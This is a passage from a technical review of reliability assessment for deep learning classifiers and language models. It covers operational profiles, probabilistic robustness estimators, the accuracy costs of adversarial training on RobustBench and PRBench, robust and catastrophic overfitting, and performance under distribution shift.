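**Each cell has one true label.** The cell size depends on the closest pair of differently labelled points found so far, and in the Siemens example the margin was only 0.3%. If the cells are too large, new labelled data will put two classes in the same cell. The procedure counts such cells as complete failures, so the estimate rises. The assessor should then divide the space again. A wrong label in an empty cell is more dangerous because nothing in the calculation reveals it. The only check is to have people label samples from those cells, which is easy for points in a square but may be impossible for images, where most cells contain nothing recognisable. Researchers dispute how well r-separation holds for real images.

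The image results depend heavily on the assumption that noise is uniform within a cell. Dong and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, more than three times the usual 8/255, because it was just below the estimated class separation. A real camera may never produce noise that strong, and changes in lighting or viewpoint don't affect each pixel independently. An assessor can test the assumption by comparing failure rates under recorded sensor noise with those under uniform noise. If the true noise distribution is unknown, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a conservative estimator that doesn't require it.

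The confidence bound assumes that the cells' estimates are independent, which can't be entirely true because the cells' probabilities must add up to 1 and neighbouring cells get their densities from the same data points. Errors that many cells share don't cancel out as independent errors do, so the bound can be much too narrow. To check, the assessor can repeat the whole procedure on fresh data and see whether the new estimates fall outside the bound more often than they should. Successive inputs may also depend on each other, as frames of a video do. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

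### Looking for failures that matter

Developers can't tell from an estimate of pmi which failures to fix. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can remove their causes, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. A system with many faults can still be reliable if those faults rarely cause failures. In Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

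Adversarial examples differ in the same way, since some lie close to inputs that a system will receive daily and others close to inputs it will never receive. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) only outlines a plan, which is to search for the examples that are relatively likely to occur in use, retrain the classifier on them, and reassess it until it reaches the required reliability.

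*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a working search for misclassified images. The method multiplies each test image's estimated density in the latent space by a quick indicator of its fragility, such as how steeply the loss changes with the pixels, and chooses the images with the highest products. It uses an indicator because measuring fragility properly would use up the testing budget. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best candidates, then looks for altered copies of each chosen image that the classifier gets wrong. Once most of the candidates are misclassified, the algorithm also favours those that look most like the original. Retraining on these examples improved overall robustness more than retraining on examples from methods that ignore the input distribution.

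The failure rate in such a search greatly overstates pmi, because the search favours fragile images. Zhao notes that importance sampling can correct for this if the tester knows how much the search favoured each kind of input. If a tester chooses some inputs ten times as often as they occur in use, each failure on them counts as a tenth of a failure.

### Newer estimators for a single cell

An assessor can replace the sampling in step 4 with any estimator of probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers on measuring it or related quantities. Many of the methods need only the classifier's outputs. The simplest is random sampling with a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value. This method needs about 18,400 samples to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence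 for any classifier.

Exact tests do better when failures are rare. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (Mu and Lim, 2024) uses the exact binomial test. If 1,000 samples contain no failures, this test puts the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Mu and Lim argue that cruder approximations can miss adversarial examples and so overestimate robustness. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) makes the same criticism and also uses hypothesis tests to obtain statistical guarantees.

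Other methods use the network's internals. One bounds the network's output between two linear functions and derives a guarantee from those bounds, while another uses gradients to steer the samples towards failures. Some estimators cover rotations and shifts of the image instead of pixel noise, which makes them better suited to many uses. For networks that predict quantities, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) gives a quick measure that suggests a likely upper limit on the mean squared error under noise.

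Assessors should check what an estimator counts as success before using its result in the formula for pmi. The 2025 guide's definition, for instance, requires only that the prediction stay constant, even if it is wrong. According to the guide, there was no benchmark for probabilistic robustness. Zhang and colleagues have since published one, but it compares training methods, so it doesn't show which estimator is most accurate.

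### Extending the method to language models

The operational profile matters even more for language models, because the same model may serve programmers, students and lawyers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next $n$ tasks without a failure. If tasks are independent and each succeeds with a known probability $\theta$, this is $\theta^n$, so a model that gets 90% of tasks right has about a 35% chance of getting ten right in a row.

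The researchers group tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python problems. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior distribution, so results on one kind of coding task also inform the estimate for another, especially where data are scarce. They then average the estimated success rates, weighted by the operational profile.

Rather than commit to one prior, they allow a range of priors and report the resulting range of estimates. This approach is called imprecise probability. They illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. A beta prior acts like a count of imaginary earlier heads and tails, and if each count can be anything from 1 to 3, the estimated chance of heads runs from 4/14 (29%) to 6/14 (43%). (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't follow from those counts.)

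The clearest result is that a model's success rate can depend heavily on the profile, meaning the proportions of different kinds of questions it receives. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but only 55% on RACE-H, a high-school reading test. With nine BoolQ questions for every RACE-H question, its success rate would be 87%, and with the proportions reversed it would be 59%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, the same change would lower the rate only from 89% to 85%.

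The evidence that the method gives more accurate estimates is weaker. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6%, the method's estimates from small samples with the correct profile were off by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the prior. A simple model with an uninformative prior was off by 0.8 points. With large samples, two of the three published ranges for the method's median lie entirely outside its 90% interval, which is impossible, so at least some of those figures must be wrong.

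In their main experiments, the researchers also used benchmark sizes in place of a real operational profile and started each task in a fresh session. Agents that carry memory between tasks violate the independence assumption. The method also tests each task only as it appears in the benchmark, so it leaves out the robustness that the classifier procedure was designed to include. Zhao's 2026 paper proposes adding robustness back by measuring how often a model still succeeds when the same task is reworded or reformatted, but no one has yet validated a complete method that does this.

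## What adversarial training does to accuracy and robustness on standard tests

Standard benchmarks take their test images from the same source as their training images, so they test adversarial training under favourable conditions. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, it usually lowers a network's clean accuracy by 7 to 13 points and raises its robust accuracy from zero to about 50%. Very large networks also trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images exceed 70% robust accuracy.

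### How much accuracy it costs

Papers on robust models report clean and robust accuracy, but rarely the accuracy of a comparable network after standard training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The models belong to four tracks, each with its own dataset, norm and radius. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points lost against best standard model | Points lost against matched architecture | Points lost, exact matches only |
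|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best standard model is often a very different kind of classifier from the adversarially trained one. CoCa, which holds the ImageNet record of 91.0% accuracy, was trained on billions of images outside ImageNet. Bunzel tried to exclude models with extra training data, but the record stayed at 91.0%, so the filter evidently didn't exclude CoCa. The best standard model is still the right baseline for a buyer who could use any classifier, because it is what the buyer would give up. Comparing models with matched architectures comes closer to measuring the effect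 of adversarial training itself.

The choice of baseline can nearly double the apparent loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, which is 12.4 points below the best standard model of any year but only 6.4 points below the best one that Bunzel lists up to 2018. The smaller figure is misleading because its baseline of 93.57% comes from a shortened leaderboard with about 20 entries, and elsewhere Bunzel cites a 2016 paper in which a similar network reached 96.0%.

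The matched figures have problems too. Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture in only 90 cases, and used a related network in 94 others. This seems to have introduced an error on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the figure Bunzel uses for the related network on CIFAR-10. With the study's most common CIFAR-100 baseline, 80.75%, the loss would be about 6 points. The average loss over exact matches, 14.0 points, is therefore more credible than 17.5, though it covers only ten models.

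Other choices make the losses look too small. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_\infty$ track used extra training data, while the matched standard networks did not. Bunzel took the ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe, although a better one was available. The ImageNet track also has half the perturbation radius of the CIFAR tracks, so its smaller loss doesn't mean that adversarial training does less harm on larger photographs.

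The averages describe the whole leaderboard and don't represent a typical method. The 98 CIFAR-10 models include a small network with mathematical guarantees and a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, as well as four supposed defences with robust accuracy below 2%.

### The most robust models

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's tables has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. It combines an adversarially trained network with MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. A later attack cut its robust accuracy to 73.10% by using a smooth approximation of the operator to calculate gradients.

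In April 2026, RobustBench therefore ranked this model second, behind the same network without MeanSparse, which has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. MeanSparse appears to have made the network harder to attack with AutoAttack, but not more robust. Two other pairs on the leaderboards show the same pattern. A CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 71.07% without MeanSparse and 68.94% with it, and a CIFAR-100 network has 42.66% without it and 42.25% with it.

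RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found under any known attack. The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences, so that developers don't tune their models to AutoAttack alone. One CIFAR-10 model's measured robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused adversarial images made for a different network.

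Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.14% on clean accuracy and 44.04% on robust accuracy, and both measures have risen since. The leading model still mislabels about one image in four under attack, but its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the standard network that RobustBench lists for comparison. This small difference is weak evidence of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the leading model is much larger than the standard network and was trained on 300 million synthetic images.

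The newest CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, and later research still relies on models of that generation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) took 17 of its ImageNet classifiers from the February 2025 leaderboard. Much of the later work tests new training methods on small networks instead of trying to set records. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists results for two earlier methods on a small network. On CIFAR-10, their clean accuracy is 81% to 82% and their robust accuracy is about 50%. On CIFAR-100, their clean accuracy is 52% to 54% and their robust accuracy is about 25%.

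The trade-off remains in these later results. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of almost five points against a combination of attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network. The method still lowered clean accuracy modestly, a drop the paper describes as common in adversarial training.

### The same network under different training methods

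Zhang and colleagues trained the same architectures with every method in their benchmark, PRBench, so they avoid the problem of finding a baseline. PRBench contains 229 models, covering 13 training methods, seven datasets and ten architectures. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, on CIFAR-10.

CVaR training uses the random perturbations with the highest losses, and AT-PR is a hybrid that uses PGD to improve probabilistic robustness. PGD and the five methods below it are forms of adversarial training. The last column gives the difference between training and test images in robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

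| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 | Train-test gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% | 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 70.48% | 0.0 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 87.75% | 68.27% | 1.1 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 98.13% | 95.46% | 27.4 |
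| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% | 25.0 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 97.74% | 94.55% | 16.1 |
| MART | 82.26% | 46.94% | 99.56% | 97.40% | 93.93% | 17.4 |
| ALP | 73.98% | 48.41% | 99.27% | 96.73% | 93.24% | 8.4 |
| CLP | 81.47% | 49.05% | 99.53% | 97.61% | 94.54% | 15.3 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 97.86% | 94.72% | 14.6 |

PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 11.0 points, more than the 7.6 points in the matched CIFAR-10 comparison. The choice of adversarial method affects clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy. The six methods' robust accuracies are within about four points of each other, but their losses of clean accuracy range from 7.3 points for KL-PGD to 20.9 for ALP.

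Training on random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial training does, but it gives no protection against a strong attack. Measured robustness again depends on the attack used. The network trained with CVaR is 41.8% accurate under ten steps of PGD and 33.5% under twenty, but 0% under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training helps most against random noise when the noise is strong. Under uniform noise with a radius of 0.12, almost four times the usual 8/255, fewer than half of the standard network's correct answers stay correct, compared with 95% for the PGD network. The PGD network also does best under Gaussian noise at the same nominal radius, scoring 91.5%, compared with 70.5% for a network trained on Gaussian noise and 30.6% for the standard network. At a radius of 0.03, nearly all of the standard network's correct answers stay correct, and uniform-noise training comes within about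 half a point of PGD.

These probabilistic scores leave out images that the network misclassifies before noise is added. The standard network's 97.64% at a radius of 0.03 is therefore based on about 95 of every 100 images, and the PGD network's 99.63% on about 84, so the higher score doesn't mean that the PGD network labels more noisy images correctly. Leaving out misclassified images may also favour adversarial training, since the remaining 84 are probably easier on average. A fairer comparison of robustness alone would test both networks on the images that both classify correctly.

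Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The improvement is free in that it requires no training beyond what developers already do for adversarial robustness. But a developer who cares only about weak random noise would lose about ten points of clean accuracy by choosing adversarial training over noise training, and each pass through the training images would take 30 seconds instead of three.

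The training radius also affects how much clean accuracy falls. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) applied single-step adversarial training to a larger CIFAR-10 network at several radii. At 4/255, clean accuracy was 85.71% and robust accuracy was 62.12%. At 8/255, they were 79.81% and 42.43%, and at 16/255, they were 58.43% and 25.89%. Robust accuracy falls as the radius grows because the attacker may also make larger changes, so these figures do not show that training at a small radius gives a more robust network.

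### Training images and test images

The PGD network in PRBench withstands the twenty-step attack on 74.5% of training images but only 49.5% of test images. This 25-point gap is much larger than the gap in clean accuracy that standard training usually produces. The standard network's gap under attack is zero only because the attack succeeds on every image in both sets.

The published gaps in probabilistic robustness make sense if Zhang and colleagues calculated them over all images, including those the network gets wrong without noise. They can't be differences between the scores in the table, because for PGD at a radius of 0.03, the test score is 99.63% and the published gap is 11.4 points, which would put the training score at 111%. If the gaps cover all images, the PGD network's accuracy under noise would be about 83.5% on test images and 95% on training images. Most of that gap would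 come from mistakes the network makes on new images even without noise, since noise changes few of its correct answers.

### Robust overfitting

A large gap matters more because robust accuracy on test images doesn't reliably improve as adversarial training goes on. It often peaks and then falls, even as robust accuracy on the training images continues to rise. In standard training, developers can usually train for as long as they like, and accuracy on new images keeps rising or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the problem robust overfitting and gave the first systematic account of it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

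In their main experiment, they trained a large CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. They cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. For the first 100 epochs training looked normal. Just after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8%, its highest value, but by the end it had fallen to 48.6%. The same happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

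| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Robust accuracy at its peak | Robust accuracy at the end | Clean accuracy at the peak | Clean accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. A developer who watched only clean accuracy, or only the training loss, would see steady progress and keep the less robust network. The ImageNet figures are less certain because Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train a published model, and the results varied widely between the last few epochs.

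The remedy is early stopping, in which developers save the weights after every epoch, attack a set of images kept out of training, and use the weights that did best. The peak values in the table overstate what this achieves, because the researchers chose them using the test images. They therefore repeated the experiment on a smaller CIFAR-10 network and held back 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point. The chosen network had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test images, only 0.2 percentage points below the best epoch.

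Early stopping also changed the comparison between training methods. The TRADES paper had reported a robust accuracy of 56.6%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on early stopping. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all newer methods of the time. A comparison of two methods is therefore unreliable unless developers choose the stopping point the same way for both.

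Other common remedies for overfitting did worse. At the end of training, two penalties on large weights gave the smaller network robust accuracies of 44.8% and 47.0%. Cutout, which masks part of each training image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made robust accuracy rise and fall more gradually but lowered its peak. Wider networks were more robust but also overfitted.

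Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier, and robust accuracy reached 59.8% at the best epoch. But it fluctuated so much between epochs that the average at the end was only 52.9%, so developers still needed to choose the stopping point carefully.

### Why robust accuracy falls late in training

Researchers have not settled on one cause. The most direct evidence comes from *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which attributes the effect to training images that the network can only memorise, because it cannot learn to classify them robustly in any way that carries over to new images. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels of these images and repeated adversarial training. The network still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on them, now with mostly wrong labels, and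 its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as before. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images made test performance far worse.

The correct labels of the unlearnable images evidently contribute almost nothing to robustness on new images. The experiment doesn't prove that memorising them is the only cause of overfitting. That would also require knowing whether overfitting disappears without them.

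*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, 2021) looks instead at how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. In a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Networks whose loss on adversarial examples was flat in this sense also had a smaller drop in robustness between training and test images. Methods that make the minimum flatter also improved robustness, which suggests that the relationship is not a coincidence. The two explanations are compatible, because memorisation could reduce robustness on test images by making the minimum less flat.

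Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. When training uses the worst perturbation of each image, a small change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst, so the gradient may jump. This lack of smoothness adds a term to their upper bound on the generalisation gap, and the term grows with the perturbation radius and the number of training steps. Experiments are consistent with both effects. Early stopping helps, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found robust overfitting to be much milder at a radius of 2/255 than at larger radii. But the upper bound can grow even if the actual gap doesn't.

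The same theory does not fully explain one of PRBench's own results, because the attack used in training must also affect the gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute PGD's large gap of 25.0 points to the lack of a penalty that keeps the network's outputs similar on the original and altered images. TRADES and MART have such a penalty and smaller gaps. But KL-PGD also lacks this penalty, and its gap is only 14.6 points, even though it differs from PGD only in how it finds the altered images.

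Other explanations involve noisy labels, differences in loss between training images, or the features networks learn for each class. A shortage of data probably contributes. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites theoretical work in which robust learning needs far more labelled examples than standard learning, even for simple kinds of data. This fits the improvement Rice and colleagues got from extra images.

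### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a single-step attack takes much less computation than training with PGD, but it can fail in the way Mądry and colleagues saw with FGSM. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero within a few epochs, while accuracy against the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. In the 2025 experiments at different radii, networks trained with FGSM at 8/255 had the highest clean accuracy of the four methods, 84.89%, and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

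Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the failure to a fixed step size. The network learns to classify correctly at the distance the attack always reaches, but not at the distances in between. In one example, a network trained at 8/255 remained accurate against an FGSM step of 6/255 but failed against a step of 2/255. Varying the step size during training helped prevent this.

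A network trained with a single-step attack can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting, or both. Developers can detect catastrophic overfitting by running PGD on a batch of training images, but this check misses robust overfitting, which appears only on images outside the training set. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a single-step method that collapsed in about half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Under a different strong attack, the safeguarded method's accuracy was within 0.1 points of a multi-step method's on the same small network.

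## What adversarial training does on shifted data, on single classes and in language models

An operational profile rarely matches a standard test set. Cameras, weather and surroundings differ under distribution shift, and some classes appear far more often than others. The average result on a standard test set can therefore overstate or understate both the gains and the losses from adversarial training.

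### How much robustness survives a shift

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models on data unlike their training data. For CIFAR-10, it used four other collections of images of the same classes, and 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, each at five severity levels. The shifted images were attacked with the norm and radius used in training. On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, 20 points for those trained in the $\ell_2$ norm, and 27 points for ImageNet models.

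The benchmark gives both clean and robust accuracy, so dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives conditional robustness before and after the shift. Here are three of the CIFAR-10 models, from one of the strongest to one of the weakest. BDM is a large network trained partly on synthetic images, and FBF was trained with a fast single-step method.

| Model | Clean accuracy, standard → shifted | Robust accuracy, standard → shifted | Conditional robustness, standard → shifted |
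|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 75.9% → 58.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% → 66.5% | 52.6% → 31.6% | 62.0% → 47.5% |
| FBF | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 52.0% → 39.0% |

Both factors in the product fall by similar proportions. BDM keeps 82% of its clean accuracy and 77% of its conditional robustness, so it keeps only 63% of its robust accuracy. An assessor who corrected only the accuracy factor for the shift would still overestimate reliability under attack.

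Li and colleagues conclude that more robust models lose more robust accuracy, so progress on standard tests brings diminishing returns. Averaged over shifted images and unfamiliar attacks, BDM loses about 30 points and FBF loses 18. But BDM started with higher robust accuracy, and the two models keep nearly the same share of what they started with, 57% for BDM and 58% for FBF. On shifted images alone, BDM keeps a larger share, 63% against 58%.

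For most shifts, a model's robust accuracy on standard images predicts its robust accuracy on shifted images very well, and the relationship is linear. By extrapolating, Li and colleagues estimated that a model with 100% robust accuracy on standard images would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. This is a long extrapolation, since the best CIFAR-10 model in their table reaches 70.7% on standard images, but it suggests that improving robust accuracy on standard images will not be enough to make it high on shifted ones.

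The line also fails for some shifts, including fog, contrast and noise. Under Gaussian noise, robust accuracy fell by 46 points with the training method HAT, compared with 9 points for the average model. An assessor also can't assume that a result under one shift holds for others, because Corso and colleagues found that accuracy under one shift predicted accuracy under another less well than ordinary accuracy did.

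Changing the attack can reduce robustness as much as changing the images. Models that resisted the attack used in training also tended to resist attacks with larger radii and in other norms. But for CIFAR-10 models trained in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, that resistance barely predicted resistance to attacks that warp the image slightly. One model ranked 70th on the standard test but third once Li and colleagues counted shifted images and unfamiliar attacks.

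### When no one attacks the shifted data

Many systems will face shifted inputs but few or no attackers. These systems need high clean accuracy on shifted data, and adversarial training has a poor record of providing it on photographs. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, which led a leaderboard for corrupted images. It scored 96.5% on standard CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% on shifted ones, a drop of 13 points. A small PGD-trained network scored 83.4% and 64.6%, a drop of 19 points. The two networks differ in more than their training, and CARD-Deck has almost no robust accuracy (1.0%), but it would still be a much better choice for a buyer who expects fog and no attackers.

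Changing the adversarial training method doesn't close a gap of that size. In *Generalist++* (2025), a small network scored 75.20% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with plain adversarial training and 77.76% with the paper's own method.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain one way in which adversarial training can make shifted accuracy worse. A classifier can recognise a duck by its shape, which is a core feature, or by the water behind it, which is a spurious feature: it accompanies ducks in the training images but doesn't make anything a duck. Moayeri and colleagues show that adversarial training can push a model towards spurious features, starting with linear regression. For weights $\theta$ and radius $\varepsilon$, the average worst-case loss is

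$$L(\theta)=\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error on unaltered inputs, and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the furthest an attacker can move the prediction. The norm $\|\theta\|_q$ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an $\ell_2$ attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

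Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature carry nearly the same signal. A model can put all its weight on the core feature, (1, 0), or split it evenly, (0.5, 0.5). Splitting cuts the length of the weight vector from 1 to 0.71, so an $\ell_2$ attacker can move the prediction only 71% as far. Training against that attacker therefore favours using the spurious feature alongside the core one.

The sum of the absolute weights is 1 either way, so splitting the weight doesn't help against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. The exception is a spurious feature with larger values. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third contributes as much to the output, and relying on that feature means the attacker can change the output only a third as much.

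Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures, two norms and five radii. In one experiment, they cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. One network trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were random instead of same-class, compared with 9.7% for its standard counterpart. The loss was larger than in standard networks for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks, but for only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. This experiment therefore provides no evidence of a general effect for $\ell_\infty$ training, which fits the theory.

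Whether this reliance does harm depends on the shift. On images with added noise or blur, which leave the background in place, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to ordinary ImageNet accuracy for all the networks. On ObjectNet, a set of photos people took at home of household objects in unusual positions, adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. The pasted images can isolate the effect of backgrounds, which ObjectNet can't do because it also changes rotation and viewpoint.

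Spurious features can also inflate a robustness score. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight colour tint that usually matched the class, and trained networks on them with standard training. The more often the tint matched the class, the better the networks withstood attacks on test images with the same tint. Part of a model's measured robustness may therefore depend on cues that will be missing when the model is deployed.

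### A case where shifted accuracy rose

Bird recordings give the opposite result. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings made by pointing a microphone at one bird and tested them on recordings from fixed outdoor microphones, with wind, other equipment and several species singing at once. The score, class mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species.

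Heinrich and colleagues used two networks and two kinds of adversarial training. One kind perturbs the input to raise the classification loss, and the other to change the network's internal representation of the sound.

| Network | Ordinary training | Attack on the representation | Attack on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AudioProtoPNet | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

These are averages over seven test sites, on unattacked recordings. The largest gain came at a noisy site in Peru, where AudioProtoPNet rose from 0.25 to 0.32. At the site where ordinary training already scored 0.68, adversarial training added almost nothing.

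Gains also tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings. The rank correlation was 0.75 for attacks on the representation and 0.43 for attacks on the loss. With only seven sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so this pattern may be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't prove that attacked inputs caused the improvement. Unlike the ordinary version, the adversarial versions also perturbed the network's weights during training and penalised differences between its outputs on clean and altered recordings. Perturbing the weights is a known way to reach flatter minima, which might improve generalisation without any attacked inputs. A control with perturbed weights and unaltered recordings would settle this.

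The networks gained more resistance to some kinds of attack than to others. Against PGD aimed at the representation, at half the radius used in training, AudioProtoPNet's score for retained performance was 0.02 out of 1 after ordinary training and 0.56 after training against attacks on the loss. PGD aimed at the loss did far more damage. At a tenth of the training radius, the same adversarial training raised the score only from 0.03 to 0.15, and at half the training radius the score was below 0.01 with or without it. Heinrich and colleagues trained with a single-step attack, which may explain this weakness. Adversarial training on photographs usually improves robustness but lowers accuracy, whereas here it improved both.

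### What separates the gains from the losses

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when perturbed training data makes a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. Their setup has one core feature, which always agrees with the label, and one spurious feature, which agrees with the label with probability $\zeta$. Each feature forms two clusters, one for each of its values. A feature's separability measures how far apart its clusters are compared with their spread. With a spread of 1, centres at −2 and 2 give a separability of 4 and an error of 2.3% from that feature alone, while centres at −1 and 1 give a separability of 1 and an error of 15.9%.

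The researchers train a linear classifier, use it to perturb the training data, and train a second classifier on the result. They then compare both on balanced data, where the spurious feature is useless. When the spurious feature almost always agrees with the label and is easier to separate than the core feature, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations lower accuracy on the balanced data. $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can raise accuracy when the spurious feature agrees with the label only moderately often, or when the core feature is easier to separate, even if the spurious correlation is very strong.

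All of this concerns linear classifiers and synthetic data. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations at every training step and found the same pattern, but they acknowledge that no one can easily measure separability in real images. Their conditions are therefore more useful for explaining a result than for predicting one. Combined with the experiments on photographs and birds, they suggest the following:

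| Condition | Favours adversarial training | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cues in use | Still match the class | No longer match the class |
| Norm used in training | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ |
| Spurious correlation in the training data | Moderate | Very strong |
| Easier feature to learn | Core | Spurious |
| Standard model's score on the shifted data | Low | High |

The last row is based mainly on the bird recordings and is the least certain. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a gain even under a favourable condition. On blurred and noisy ImageNet photographs, where the backgrounds stayed in place, adversarially trained networks only avoided a further loss beyond their lower ordinary accuracy.

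### The average hides the hard classes

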